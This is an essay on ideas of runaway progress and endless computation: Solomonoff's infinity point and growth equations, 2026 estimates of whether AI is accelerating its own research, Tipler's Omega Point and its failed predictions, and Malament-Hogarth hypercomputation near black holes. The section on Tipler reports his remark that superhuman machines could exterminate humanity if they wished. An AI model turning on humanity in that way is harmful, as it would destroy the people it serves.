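The c² term makes this a form of hyperbolic growth, so c reaches infinity at a finite date, which Solomonoff called the infinity point. If R is 1, meaning that a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community, c reaches infinity in about four and a half years. If R is 0.1, it takes about 11 years, and if R is 0.01, about 21 and a half. Cutting the budget by a factor of a hundred lengthens the wait less than fivefold, because falling prices soon matter more than the budget.

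To estimate a date for the infinity point, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion. If the price halved every four years, they would cost $100 million by 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on would bring the infinity point about 11 years later, around 2036.

He didn't expect to reach infinity. He wrote that when infinities like this turn up in science, they usually mean that the equations are breaking down. He thought a hundredfold expansion of the scientific community, his milestone G, was very likely within those 11 years. Its effect would be like presenting people with relativity, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, nuclear weapons and computers in a single year. He worried about his assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, because that had always required radically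 new technologies. He had only "a faith based on performance of the past" that more would be discovered. So his calculation, unlike Good's argument, needs one of Kurzweil's trends to get started.

Özkural (2011), in *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability*, also expects only a finite speed-up, and notes that the equations leave out the time researchers waste repeating one another's searches when they don't share results. Patents and secrecy could therefore slow progress just when machines could speed it up. Solomonoff had an afterthought that would make progress faster than the equations predict. One machine with the capacity of many scientists should get much more done than the same number of separate scientists, because its parts can share everything they know. He also suspected that he had underestimated the price of hardware equivalent to a brain by a factor of 3 to 10, and expected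 the two errors to partly cancel.

### When improvement runs away

Solomonoff's result comes from a simple pattern. Suppose a community of machine researchers takes two years to double its own capacity. The doubled community works twice as fast, so if the next doubling requires the same amount of work, it takes one year. The one after takes six months, and the total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

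After ten doublings the community is a thousand times as capable, and infinitely many further doublings fit into the remaining day and a half. The thirtieth doubling takes about a tenth of a second. If that doubling required a new chip, someone would have to design, manufacture and install it in that time, so the pattern must fail well before then.

It can also fail much earlier, because later doublings may require more work. People find the easy improvements first, a pattern economists call diminishing returns to research. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, the doubled workforce only just keeps up, and every doubling takes two years. If each takes three times as much, progress slows down.

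The general law dx/dt = kx^r covers all these cases. For r other than 1, integrating it gives

x^(1−r) = x₀^(1−r) − (r − 1)kt.

When r is greater than 1, the right-hand side falls to zero at t = x₀^(1−r)/((r − 1)k), and x becomes infinite at that time. When r is less than 1, the right-hand side rises forever, and x grows only as a power of time. With r = ½, for example, x eventually grows like t². Each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. Diminishing returns lower r, from 2 if every doubling takes the same work to 1 if each takes twice the work of the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes two years.

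| r | Work for each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 4.0 years | 4.0 years |
| 1.5 | 1.41 | 6.6 years | 6.8 years |
| 1.1 | 1.87 | 15 years | 30 years |
| 1 | 2.00 | 20 years | never |
| 0.9 | 2.14 | 28 years | never |
| 0.5 | 2.83 | 150 years | never |

Whether r is above 1 is decisive mathematically but matters less in practice. At r = 1.1 a thousandfold improvement takes 15 years and at 0.9 it takes 28, and people living through either would probably say technology had transformed human affairs. The effect of an r slightly above 1 can also take decades to become noticeable. The length of the first doubling matters as much as r over any period a forecaster is likely to care about.

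Solomonoff's equations assume no diminishing returns, but mild ones would not remove the infinity point. Suppose each doubling of computing power per dollar, x, takes 2^β times as much research as the last. The second equation becomes d(ln x)/dt = Acx^(−β), and once x is large, it grows at a rate proportional to x^((3−β)/2). That exponent is above 1 whenever β is below 1, so the equations still reach infinity in a finite time as long as each doubling takes less than twice the research of the one before.

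Diminishing returns are real. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) cites work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found research effort rising while research productivity fell across a range of industries, products and firms. It also argues that progress can accelerate in calendar time even as each step gets harder, if researchers become more numerous or waste less effort repeating old work, as they did after the invention of writing and printing. Bloom's finding shows that β is above zero. To rule out an explosion, a critic has to show that the work required grows faster than the machines' ability to do it.

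### McDermott and Goertzel

In 2006, the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI*, in which Drew McDermott of Yale University criticised Kurzweil's book. Ben Goertzel, who preferred the term "artificial general intelligence" to "human-level AI", replied a year later in *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity*. He found McDermott's arguments against iterated self-improvement "wanting". Proulx (2007) lists three objections from McDermott in a summary of Goertzel's article.

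McDermott complained that Kurzweil offers no proof that a singularity is coming. This is true, and the lack of proof counts against Kurzweil's confident dates, but no forecast of this kind can be proved. Goertzel himself thought Kurzweil too confident and wanted confidence intervals. He preferred to lay out a range of scenarios, from dead ends and steady progress to several kinds of singularity.

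McDermott also argued that scanning a brain into a computer wouldn't give us an understanding of intelligence. This is a strong objection to Kurzweil's route, which requires engineers to extract general principles from the scans, but a weaker one to self-improvement in general. A working copy of a brain could run fast and in large numbers before anyone understood it, and a self-improving machine need not come from a brain. Goertzel proposed raising AI systems in virtual worlds, for example as talking parrots in Second Life that would learn language from thousands of human users. The language models that now help write their successors' code were developed by neither route, though they learned from a great many people, as Goertzel's parrots would have.

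The remaining objection, that machines can't increase their abilities without limit, is surely correct, but hardly anyone's conclusion depends on unlimited growth. A hundredfold increase would have been enough for Solomonoff. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) define an intelligence explosion as a fairly rapid chain of events leading to systems whose capabilities far surpass those of humanity as a whole, which requires only a finite increase. A critic would need to show that the limit is close to the human level, or give a reason to expect slow progress towards a distant one.

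Goertzel was therefore right that these three objections don't refute iterated self-improvement. But rebutting them doesn't establish it, because none of them is about how quickly the returns to research diminish. Without an estimate of that rate, Good's fourth step was no better supported in 2007 than in 1965.

### The evidence in late 2026

Researchers have since estimated those returns from the record of past software and AI research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite studies which found that the growing stock of discoveries would not by itself make progress speed up, and they ask whether it could with help from AI systems. They look for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up even if the supply of human researchers, computing power and other outside inputs stays fixed. A note from the AI evaluation group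 METR (2026), where two of the nine authors work, explains that they avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only for full automation.

Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. Cunningham and colleagues work with elasticities, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 percent change in another. The elasticity of new algorithmic progress with respect to A plays the same part as r, and in their basic model it is a sum:

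r = (direct effect of A on progress) + (effect of A on AI ability) × (effect of AI ability on progress).

The direct effect measures how much past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, it is well below 1. The second term, Good's feedback loop, has to make up the difference.

The paper measures AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each tripled every year. This implies that research inputs must double with each doubling of efficiency to keep the pace steady, which is the borderline case in the table above. A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, so AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15 percent.

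Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9 percent per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported in a survey that Claude makes them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain spread over 16 points is 9 percent per point. The fourfold figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey estimated their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would be only about 4 percent per point.

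On these numbers, AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration, but that conclusion could easily change. If the whole fourfold gain came during the last eight points, the recent rate would be about 19 percent per point, above the threshold. The threshold could also be wrong. The authors list one estimate that algorithmic efficiency is growing tenfold a year. At that rate, if research inputs still tripled, the threshold would drop to about 7 percent. Faster growth in research inputs would raise it again. The authors call the calculation "back-of-the-envelope" and believe the feedback is getting stronger.

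Even if an acceleration began, it might not last. If training a model involves two equally expensive processes and AI can improve only one of them, the most it could do is halve the cost, by making that process free. Human judgement, data or computing power for experiments could also become a bottleneck. AI might become very good at tasks with quick, checkable results, such as making code run faster, without improving much at work whose results are slow or hard to judge. METR's note doesn't find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming and doesn't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. In a 2025 METR study, experts gave a median 20 percent chance, and practised forecasters 8 percent, that the growth rate of effective computing (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029.

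The measurements that AI companies report about themselves have risen more sharply. *RSI Is the New AGI* cites Anthropic figures showing that Claude writes 80 percent of the company's code, up from less than 5 percent before the company previewed its coding tool. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also reports that engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When Anthropic compared its models' decisions about AI research with people's, the 2025 models came out ahead half the time and Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, came out ahead 64 percent of the time. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily AI spending rises from almost nothing in February to roughly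 $600 in late August.

Most of these figures measure how much the companies use AI. A lab can produce eight times as much code without making discoveries eight times as fast, and spending is a cost of research rather than a result. The comparison of research decisions comes closer to what Good had in mind, but choosing well between options is only part of designing a better machine.

Looking at one company at a time could also miss the effect. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models several research organisations together and finds that shared improvements can make progress across the field self-amplifying even when no single organisation's progress is. *From Grind to Grasp*, published this month, proposes a more direct test. Each system in a series must help build a successor that needs less effort to make the next improvement of similar size, or that gets further on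 the same resources. The companies could apply this test by giving successive models the same research problem and recording how much work each one needs. Their productivity surveys can't replace it, because they ask people how much AI helps them.

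## The Omega Point, from Teilhard to Tipler

Solomonoff's equations reach infinity on a definite date, but he expected them to break down first. Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist at Tulane University in New Orleans, believes that one quantity really will become infinite, namely the number of thoughts that living things have before the universe ends. He expects most of them to occur in the last moments of a collapsing universe, billions of years from now, and he calls the end state the Omega Point. He took the name from the Jesuit priest and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who used it for the convergence of all minds in God. (The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber has since used "Omega" for a date in human history, which is a different idea.)

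### Teilhard's converging minds

Teilhard set out his theory in *The Phenomenon of Man*, which the Church did not let him publish. It appeared in French in 1955, the year he died, and in English in 1959.

Teilhard held that everything in nature has an inner side as well as an outer one, and that the inner side grows richer as matter becomes more complex. It is negligible in an atom, greater in a cell and greater still in an animal with a brain. In human beings it becomes reflective, so that we know that we know things. He concluded that evolution moves towards greater complexity and consciousness together.

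He thought this process continued in human society. He popularised the word "noosphere" for the layer of thought around the Earth, by analogy with the biosphere, the layer of living things. Other animals had split into separate species as they spread, but people had filled a round planet and had nowhere else to go. Their growing numbers and better communications therefore pressed them closer together. Teilhard extended this trend to a point where all minds would unite, which he called Omega.

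Teilhard believed that a true union, such as love, makes each member more fully a person, so he did not think people would dissolve into a single mass. He reasoned that only a person could unite people in this way, so Omega had to be personal. It also had to exist already, since something that does not yet exist cannot attract anything, and it had to be independent of the Earth, which will perish. He identified Omega with God.

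Brains grew larger in some lines of descent, and communications have drawn people together. But Teilhard gave no unit for measuring complexity or consciousness and no law of growth, so nobody could calculate when the convergence would come or say what would count as evidence against it. His argument from this trend to God depends on his view of what human hope requires.

Tipler (1989), in *The Omega Point as Eschaton*, presented what he called a falsifiable physical theory. He traced its origins to atheist materialism, starting with the Marxist scientist John Bernal, but said it had more in common with Teilhard's Omega Point than the name. He kept Teilhard's ideas that mind spreads until it governs its whole world, that minds converge on one point, and that this point is in some sense a person. He replaced consciousness with information processing, and the noosphere with machines spread throughout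 the universe. He also expected minds to end up controlling all matter, rather than finally leaving it behind as Teilhard believed.

### Thinking forever in a cold universe

According to an interview in Horgan (2024), *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?*, Tipler's immediate inspiration was the physicist Freeman Dyson's 1979 paper "Time Without End". Dyson asked whether life could last forever in a universe that keeps expanding and cooling.

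Erasing one bit of information takes an energy of at least k_B T ln 2, where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Bits therefore get cheaper as the universe cools. Dyson supposed that living things slow down in proportion to the temperature, so that they think at a rate proportional to T and use power in proportion to T². If T falls as 1/t, where t is the age of the universe, then

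total thought ∝ ∫ dt/t, which grows without limit, and

total energy ∝ ∫ dt/t², which stays finite.

In Dyson's scheme, each time the universe becomes ten times older, its inhabitants have as many thoughts as they did during the previous tenfold increase, using a tenth of the energy. Very cold creatures could not radiate their waste heat fast enough if they thought continuously, so Dyson has them hibernate for longer and longer periods.

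Krauss and Starkman (1999), in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, considered the same question after astronomers had found signs that the expansion was accelerating. As *The Beginning and the End* (2013) summarises their criticism of Dyson, no finite system can perform infinitely many computations on a finite amount of energy, because sophisticated thinking has to erase information, which takes energy. In a universe that accelerates forever, the cosmic horizon gives off a faint heat radiation that sets a lowest temperature, so Dyson could not reply that the energy needed to erase a bit falls towards zero. Tipler, in *The Ultimate Future of the Universe, Black Hole Event Horizon Topologies, Holography*, puts this temperature at about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero. Erasing a bit then takes at least 2 × 10⁻⁵³ joules, so the energy in the whole mass of the Sun would be enough to erase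 at most about 10¹⁰⁰ bits.

Tipler had a different complaint, which the philosopher John Leslie explained in a 1995 review for the London Review of Books. Dyson's creatures would live in separate regions of finite complexity, so they would eventually have to repeat their thoughts. Tipler regarded this "Eternal Return" as a horror, and the wish to avoid it shaped his theory. Leslie didn't think repetition was a horror, since an exact repetition of a happy experience is just as happy as the original and can't become boring.

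### The universe Tipler needs

Tipler counts as living anything that encodes information which natural selection preserves, and he defines a person as a computer program that can pass the Turing test. He doesn't deny that people love, worship and enjoy music, but he thinks that these activities are all information processing at the level of physics. He can then say exactly what it would mean for life to last forever:

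- Information processing continues along at least one path through spacetime until the end of time.
- The total amount processed in the region in contact with that path is infinite.
- The amount stored can grow without limit as the end approaches.

The storage condition prevents the Eternal Return, because a machine must eventually repeat itself if it has a fixed number of states, but not necessarily if its memory keeps growing.

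Tipler's *Cosmological Limits on Computation* (1986) presents the problem as one about computers. A true universal Turing machine needs unlimited memory, so nobody can build one unless the universe allows an infinite number of bits. Tipler concluded that this would require a closed universe that ends in a single point. He developed the theory for a general audience in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994). Other researchers have proposed using black holes for computation instead of waiting for the end of the universe.

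A closed universe has a finite volume but no edge, much as the surface of a ball has a finite area but no edge. In Tipler's theory, the universe's gravity eventually stops its expansion and pulls everything back into a final singularity. In an ordinary collapse, which proceeds evenly in all directions, the universe ends before light can travel all the way around it. Event horizons cut distant regions off from one another, and the living things in them can no longer share what they know.

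If there were no event horizons, signals from everywhere could reach everyone until the end. Tipler describes this with the c-boundary, a mathematical boundary of spacetime that treats two histories as ending at the same point if the same events could have influenced both. In a uniform collapse, histories in different places have different endpoints. Without horizons, they all share one endpoint, the Omega Point, which completes spacetime but is not a place in it. *Contributions of Tipler's Omega Point Theory* (Birtel, 1995) compares it to the north pole, the single point a mathematician adds to an infinite plane to turn it into a sphere.

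To prevent horizons, the universe has to collapse unevenly. It must shrink along one direction so that light can travel all the way around it in that direction, then along another, and so on infinitely many times. Such a collapse is infinitely unlikely to happen by chance. But Tipler's colleague John Barrow had shown that the final collapse of a closed universe is chaotic, so tiny changes have large effects, and Tipler argues that intelligent beings could use this chaos to steer the collapse.

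They would need to be everywhere by about the time the collapse began. Tipler's solution is a robot probe that builds copies of itself from asteroids. In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007) he calculates that probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could cover the galaxy within a few million years. In his 1994 book he imagines hundred-gram computers, each carrying ten thousand simulated people to distant galaxies.

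The uneven collapse would also provide energy. Radiation travelling along the shrinking direction heats up more than radiation travelling across it, and this temperature difference, which an evenly hot universe would lack, could drive an engine. Tipler explains the supply in terms of gravitational energy, which is negative and becomes more negative as things move closer together. If the total energy of a closed universe is always zero, as he says Roger Penrose showed, the positive energy available to life can grow without limit as the universe shrinks. Other physicists doubt that a closed universe has a meaningful total energy, but the uneven heating of radiation does not depend on that idea.

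### Infinitely many bits in a finite time

The number of bits that life could process is at most

N = ∫ P dt/(k_B T ln 2),

where P is the usable power. Tipler's universe gets hotter, so each bit costs more than the last. As *Universe creation on a computer* points out, an infinite number of bits then requires an infinite amount of energy, whereas Dyson hoped to manage on a finite amount.

Let R be the size of the universe. The temperature of radiation rises as 1/R, so T = b/R for some constant b. In the simplest case the energy collected also grows as 1/R, so E = a/R. Since P dt is the energy collected in a short time, dE, the integral from a starting size R₀ becomes

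N = ∫ dE/(k_B T ln 2) = [a/(b k_B ln 2)] ln(R₀/R).

The logarithm grows without limit as R approaches zero, so N is infinite. Each time the universe halves in size, life collects twice as much energy as during the previous halving but needs twice as much for each bit, so it processes the same number of bits. If R shrinks as the square root of the time left, as it does in a uniform collapse dominated by radiation, each halving takes three-quarters of the remaining time. Infinitely many halvings therefore fit into a finite time.

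But this simplest case doesn't satisfy the storage condition. In *Genesis*, Tipler uses a limit due to the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, which says that a sphere of radius R containing energy E can hold at most

I = 2πER/(ħc ln 2) bits,

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. If E grows only as 1/R, then ER is constant and the memory stops growing. Life could process infinitely many bits but would have to repeat itself.

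An uneven collapse can supply more energy. In standard cosmology, the energy density associated with the unevenness grows as 1/R⁶ while the volume shrinks as R³, so the total energy grows as 1/R³. If life could use a fixed share of it, both N and the limit on memory would grow as 1/R². The arithmetic therefore doesn't rule out Tipler's theory, provided that some machine can collect the energy and compute with it no matter how high the temperature rises.

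The cosmologists George Ellis and D. H. Coule challenged the memory calculation in 1992. They argued that near the final singularity Bekenstein's limit takes another form, in which the maximum information is proportional to R² and so falls to zero. Tipler replies that this form applies only where there are event horizons. In a closed universe without them, he says, it would violate the second law of thermodynamics, which forbids entropy from decreasing, once the radiation reached about 50,000 GeV. (A GeV, or gigaelectronvolt, is roughly the energy in the mass of a proton.) Physicists expect the second law to hold far above that energy. His reply is reasonable, but it doesn't show that anyone could build the memory.

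### Eternity and the resurrection of the dead

Tipler's universe ends after a finite time on an ordinary clock. He thinks such a clock is the wrong measure near the end and prefers "experiential time", which counts the experiences of living things. If they think faster and faster without limit, they have infinitely many experiences and never reach a last one. Tipler also suggests counting each trip of light round the universe as one tick, which again gives infinitely many ticks.

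The dead share in this eternity because future computers will simulate them perfectly, or emulate them. Tipler identifies a person with a pattern, so he thinks a perfect emulation of a dead person is the same person alive again. The computers wouldn't need records of the dead. Bekenstein's limit implies that something with the mass and size of a human being can hold at most about 2.6 × 10⁴⁵ bits, so the number of possible human states is finite, though enormous. A computer with unlimited memory could emulate all of them, including everyone who has ever lived, and would eventually need only a negligible fraction of its resources to do so.

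Leslie found several explanations in Tipler's book for why anyone would recover the past. Future engineers might need exact knowledge of it to steer a chaotic universe. They might enjoy recovering it for its own sake, or love us and want to compensate us for our miseries. Tipler uses game theory to argue that cooperative beings would prevail. But selfish strategies can return in simulated populations once most players are cooperative, so game theory doesn't guarantee a benevolent ending.

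Tipler isn't worried about superhuman AI, though his reason depends on the rest of his theory. He told Horgan that he and Kurzweil had both predicted human-level AI by 2030, and that superhuman machines could exterminate humanity if they wished. But he argues that machines that understood physics would know they could resurrect us, and would regard killing us as "putting us on ice".

In *Colonising the Galaxies*, the philosopher Graham Oppy objects that an emulation only represents a person. A perfect representation of a body contains no flesh and blood, and he argues that a perfect representation of someone's conscious states contains no consciousness either. People who think the mind is a program will not accept the comparison, since a computer really runs a program rather than just representing it.

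Oppy has a better argument against survival by duplication. Even if future engineers built a robot that behaved exactly as he does, little or nothing about his life would have caused it to exist, and they could build many such robots, perhaps one for each minute of his life. On his Fourmilab site, John Walker, a founder of the software company Autodesk, extends Kurzweil's puzzle about being copied in his sleep to people who have died. If a copy running today would not be him, Walker can't see why a copy made an immense time after his death would be. Tipler answers that identity depends only on pattern, not on continuity over time. That implies that a living Walker and his copy would be the same person, even though their experiences would immediately begin to differ.

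### Life at the end of a collapsing universe

*The Physics of Immortality* was a bestseller, but its most famous review was hostile. In *Nature* in 1994, Ellis called the book "a masterpiece of pseudoscience". Oppy quotes Ellis's main physical objection, which was that the rising temperature would break apart molecules and atoms, and then atomic nuclei, leaving nothing that could store complex information or process it in a controlled way.

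Tipler agrees that flesh and silicon would not survive, but expects life to move to new materials. No known law forbids computing with hot plasma, so Ellis has not proved that it is impossible. But Tipler needs an endless series of replacements, each working at higher temperatures than the last, and he hasn't described one that would work after protons and neutrons had dissolved. He also told Horgan that almost all the computation would happen when the universe was smaller than the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres. Nobody has tested any theory of physics at that scale. *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, a guide to research on the far future, calls Tipler's 1986 article the basic paper on its subject. It also warns that work on the future of life is less well founded than work on the future of stars, because scientists have no deep theory of life.

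Leslie raised the related problem that quantum effects might blur everything in the last stages of the collapse. Tipler's answer depends on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome occurs in some branch of reality. He adds a boundary condition that every history ends in an Omega Point with life surviving all the way, so branches in which quantum blurring destroyed all observers would not exist. Leslie thought it could be unscientific to believe only in the very unusual branches that remain. The boundary condition also assumes the survival that Tipler wanted to explain, so it can't be evidence that life will survive.

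In a letter about Leslie's review, Adrian Bowyer of the University of Bath argued that a finite universe governed by quantum mechanics has only a finite number of possible arrangements, and that this rules out infinite progress. That would be decisive if the number were fixed, but in Tipler's theory it increases without limit as the available energy grows. The argument therefore fails unless a critic also shows that life can't obtain or use that energy.

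### The discovery of accelerating expansion

In 1998 two teams of astronomers found that distant exploding stars were fainter than they would be if the universe's expansion were slowing. They concluded that the expansion was speeding up. The usual explanation is dark energy, which fills empty space and pushes galaxies apart. Its simplest form is a cosmological constant, whose density never changes.

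*The Beginning and the End* argues that the discovery of the universe's accelerating expansion refutes the core assumption of Tipler's theory, because a universe that accelerates forever will not collapse. Tipler accepts that endless acceleration would refute his theory. He told Horgan that he had expected a period of acceleration but had placed it in the contracting phase, which he called "the worst mistake of my life".

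In 2007 Tipler proposed that life will stop the acceleration of the universe's expansion. According to the Standard Model of particle physics, the Higgs field, which gives other particles their mass, has a constant value throughout space. Tipler says this field contributes an enormous negative energy, which a positive cosmological constant almost exactly cancels. The cancellation would be perfect if the Higgs field were in its lowest energy state. He thinks the surplus of matter over antimatter keeps the field slightly above that state, leaving a small positive remainder that we observe as dark energy.

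If so, converting the surplus matter into energy would end the acceleration. Tipler predicts that our descendants will do this for their own benefit. Turning hydrogen into helium, as the Sun does, releases only 0.7 percent of the hydrogen's mass as energy, while his process would release all of it.

But they could travel only about 10 billion light years before the expansion of the universe put everything else out of reach, and the matter would have to disappear everywhere. Tipler therefore concludes that other civilisations must exist, roughly one in each region of that size. On his account, they will all do the same without being able to coordinate. In his 1994 book he had taken our failure to detect aliens as a sign that there are none. No experiment has produced the process he needs, and his link between surplus matter and dark energy is not part of the standard theory.

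Tipler is confident because he now believes he can prove the Omega Point from known physics, whereas in 1994 he only explored what would follow if life survived. The proof starts from unitarity, the rule in quantum mechanics that earlier and later states determine each other, so no information disappears. Stephen Hawking had calculated that black holes slowly evaporate, and argued that this destroys the information inside them. Tipler concludes that the universe must end before any black hole has completely evaporated, and must therefore collapse. If event horizons remained near the end, he argues, Bekenstein's limit would force the entropy of the universe towards zero, which would violate the second law of thermodynamics, so there can be no horizons. A collapse without horizons is infinitely improbable unless someone steers it, so he concludes that life must be there to steer it.

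Martin Rees, another cosmologist, objected at a conference that many physicists don't accept Hawking's claim about lost information. Hawking abandoned it in 2004. If the information escapes as a black hole evaporates, unitarity doesn't require the universe to collapse, and the proof fails at its first step. Tipler replies that his solution, unlike its rivals, needs no new laws of physics. But it makes large assumptions to avoid them, since it requires the universe's expansion to reverse and requires civilisations that nobody has seen.

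### Deutsch's partial defence

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, took the theory more seriously than most of his colleagues. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997) he argued that it must be physically possible to build a universal computer, one that can simulate any environment the laws of physics allow. In its strongest form, this principle requires unlimited memory and unlimited computation steps. Tipler's universe was the only kind then known to provide both, so Deutsch accepted the Omega Point as the best available account of the far future.

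David Deutsch didn't accept Tipler's theology. The inhabitants of such a universe would have only finite knowledge at any moment, so they could make mistakes, and he saw little reason to identify them with the God of any religion. His defence of Tipler's scenario also depended on the universe eventually collapsing. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he treated dark energy as ruling that scenario out. He suggested that future beings might instead use dark energy to power computations that kept slowing down but never stopped, which is closer to Dyson's picture.

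### Tipler's predictions

Tipler has always insisted that observations could prove him wrong. A letter in The New York Review of Books defending his 1986 book with Barrow predicts a closed universe and a power law for the masses of particles. Clark (2001), in *Re: Tipler's Conjectures*, lists two numerical predictions. The Hubble constant, which measures how fast the universe is expanding, would be at most 45 kilometres per second per megaparsec, and the mass of the Higgs boson would be 220 GeV, give or take 20.

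| Prediction | Observation so far | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Higgs boson of about 220 GeV | About 125 GeV | Wrong |
| Hubble constant of 45 or less | Roughly 67 to 73 | Wrong |
| Expansion followed by collapse | Accelerating expansion | Contradicted if the acceleration lasts |
| Closed universe | Space very close to flat | Undecided |
| Power law for particle masses | Too few particles and too low energies | Untested |
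| Background radiation that doesn't interact with right-handed electrons | Tipler reports a supporting signal | Unconfirmed |

The Big Questions' *This Particular God, at Least, Appears to Be Dead* (2011) announced that Tipler's Higgs prediction had failed as soon as physicists saw the first signs of the particle. They confirmed its discovery in 2012. The measured mass is further below Tipler's range than any reasonable margin of error could explain.

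The prediction about background radiation comes from Tipler's later work. He argues that this faint radiation, left over from the early universe, isn't ordinary light and should therefore pass through some materials more easily. The investor Peter Thiel paid for equipment to test this, and Tipler told Horgan in 2024 that he saw the expected signal every time. The result is weak evidence until an independent group repeats the measurement. Even then it would support only his account of the early universe, not the claim that life will survive until the universe ends.

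Tipler conceded to Horgan that most of his original predictions were wrong, and said this was because he had been mistaken about when the acceleration would occur. That is a fair reason to revise a theory, but the version that made definite numerical predictions has failed, and the surviving version depends mainly on what unknown civilisations will do in the distant future.

### Could the universe still collapse?

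Recent measurements have made a collapse somewhat more plausible. In March 2025 the team behind the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, which maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona, reported signs that dark energy is weakening. Combined with other observations, its data favoured evolving dark energy over a cosmological constant by between 2.8 and 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which catalogue of exploding stars the team used. Physicists usually want five before they claim a discovery.

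The universe would collapse only if the energy of empty space became negative, or if the universe were closed and its dark energy faded enough for gravity to reverse the expansion. A flat universe whose dark energy faded to zero would still expand forever. In *The Lifespan of our Universe* (2025), the physicists Hoang Nhan Luu, Yu-Cheng Qiu and Henry Tye fitted a model with a negative cosmological constant to the new data. In their best fit, the universe stops expanding in about 11 billion years and collapses about 20 billion years from now. In other models that fit the same data, the universe never collapses.

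A collapse that soon would create a new problem for Tipler's theory. By his own 2007 figures, the curvature of space contributes much less than 1 percent of the total that determines how the universe expands. Even at 1 percent, the far side of a closed universe would be about 450 billion light years away. In 20 billion years, light could cover only a few tens of billions of light years, measured by today's distances. Our descendants could not reach most of the universe before it ended, and the civilisations Tipler assumes exist elsewhere would have to start steering the collapse without ever having exchanged a signal.

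## Black holes and spacetime singularities as computers

In Tipler's theory, living things could carry out infinitely many computations only if the whole universe collapsed. Popular accounts sometimes give black holes the same role, but they tend to treat two separate claims as one. The first, from general relativity, is that in some possible spacetimes an observer could learn the result of an endless computation after a finite wait. The second, mostly from quantum mechanics, is that a black hole would be the most compact computer that physics allows. That computer would be finite, and it could solve only problems that an ordinary computer could also solve with enough time and memory.

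### An endless search and a finite wait

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A computer can check 4 = 2 + 2, 6 = 3 + 3, 8 = 3 + 5 and so on, and each check takes a finite time. If the conjecture is false, the computer will eventually find an even number that is not the sum of two primes. If it is true, the search goes on forever, and the lack of a counterexample never proves anything about the numbers not yet checked.

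General relativity suggests a way round this, because clocks that travel by different routes can record different times. In a Malament-Hogarth spacetime, which takes its name from the philosophers David Malament and Mark Hogarth, the difference can be infinite. Such a spacetime contains a path γ and an event p such that

∫ dτ = ∞ along γ, and every point of γ lies in the past of p.

Here τ is the time on a clock that travels along γ, and the past of p consists of all the events from which a signal no faster than light could reach p. A computer on γ therefore has infinite time to work, and at any moment it can send a message that reaches p. An observer who starts beside the computer can travel to p in a finite time on her own clock.

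Before they part, she programs the computer to send a signal if it finds an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. If she receives the signal, the conjecture is false. If she reaches p without receiving one, the computer's infinite search found no counterexample, so the conjecture is true. Wüthrich (2014), in *A quantum-information-theoretic complement to a general-relativistic implementation of a beyond-Turing computer*, stresses that the computer never speeds up, unlike the machines in Tipler's collapsing universe.

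Strictly speaking, Goldbach's conjecture is computable, because it has one answer and some very short program prints it, though nobody knows which program. But the same arrangement would also solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will ever stop. The observer would run the program on the computer and have it send a signal if the program stopped. Turing proved that no Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve the halting problem in every case. Computing what no Turing machine can compute is called hypercomputation.

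A Malament-Hogarth spacetime is easy to write down. Welch (2018), in *The extent of computation in Malament-Hogarth spacetimes*, describes a toy example that removes a point from ordinary flat spacetime and stretches times and distances without limit around the hole. A path towards the missing point then lasts forever. The example shows that the definition is consistent, but it gives no reason to think anything similar exists in nature.

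### The rotating black hole

In 2001 Etesi and Németi, in *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times*, proposed a more natural setting. Stars rotate, so the black holes they leave behind should rotate too, and Einstein's equations give a rotating black hole two horizons. If m is its mass and a is its angular momentum per unit of mass, both expressed as lengths, the horizons are at

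r = m ± √(m² − a²).

For a black hole of ten million solar masses with a = 0.8m, the outer horizon is at about 24 million kilometres and the inner one at about 6 million. The computer stays outside in a stable circular orbit and runs forever. The observer falls freely through the outer horizon and, after a finite time, reaches the inner one at the point p, so any signal the computer ever sends her arrives before she crosses the inner horizon.

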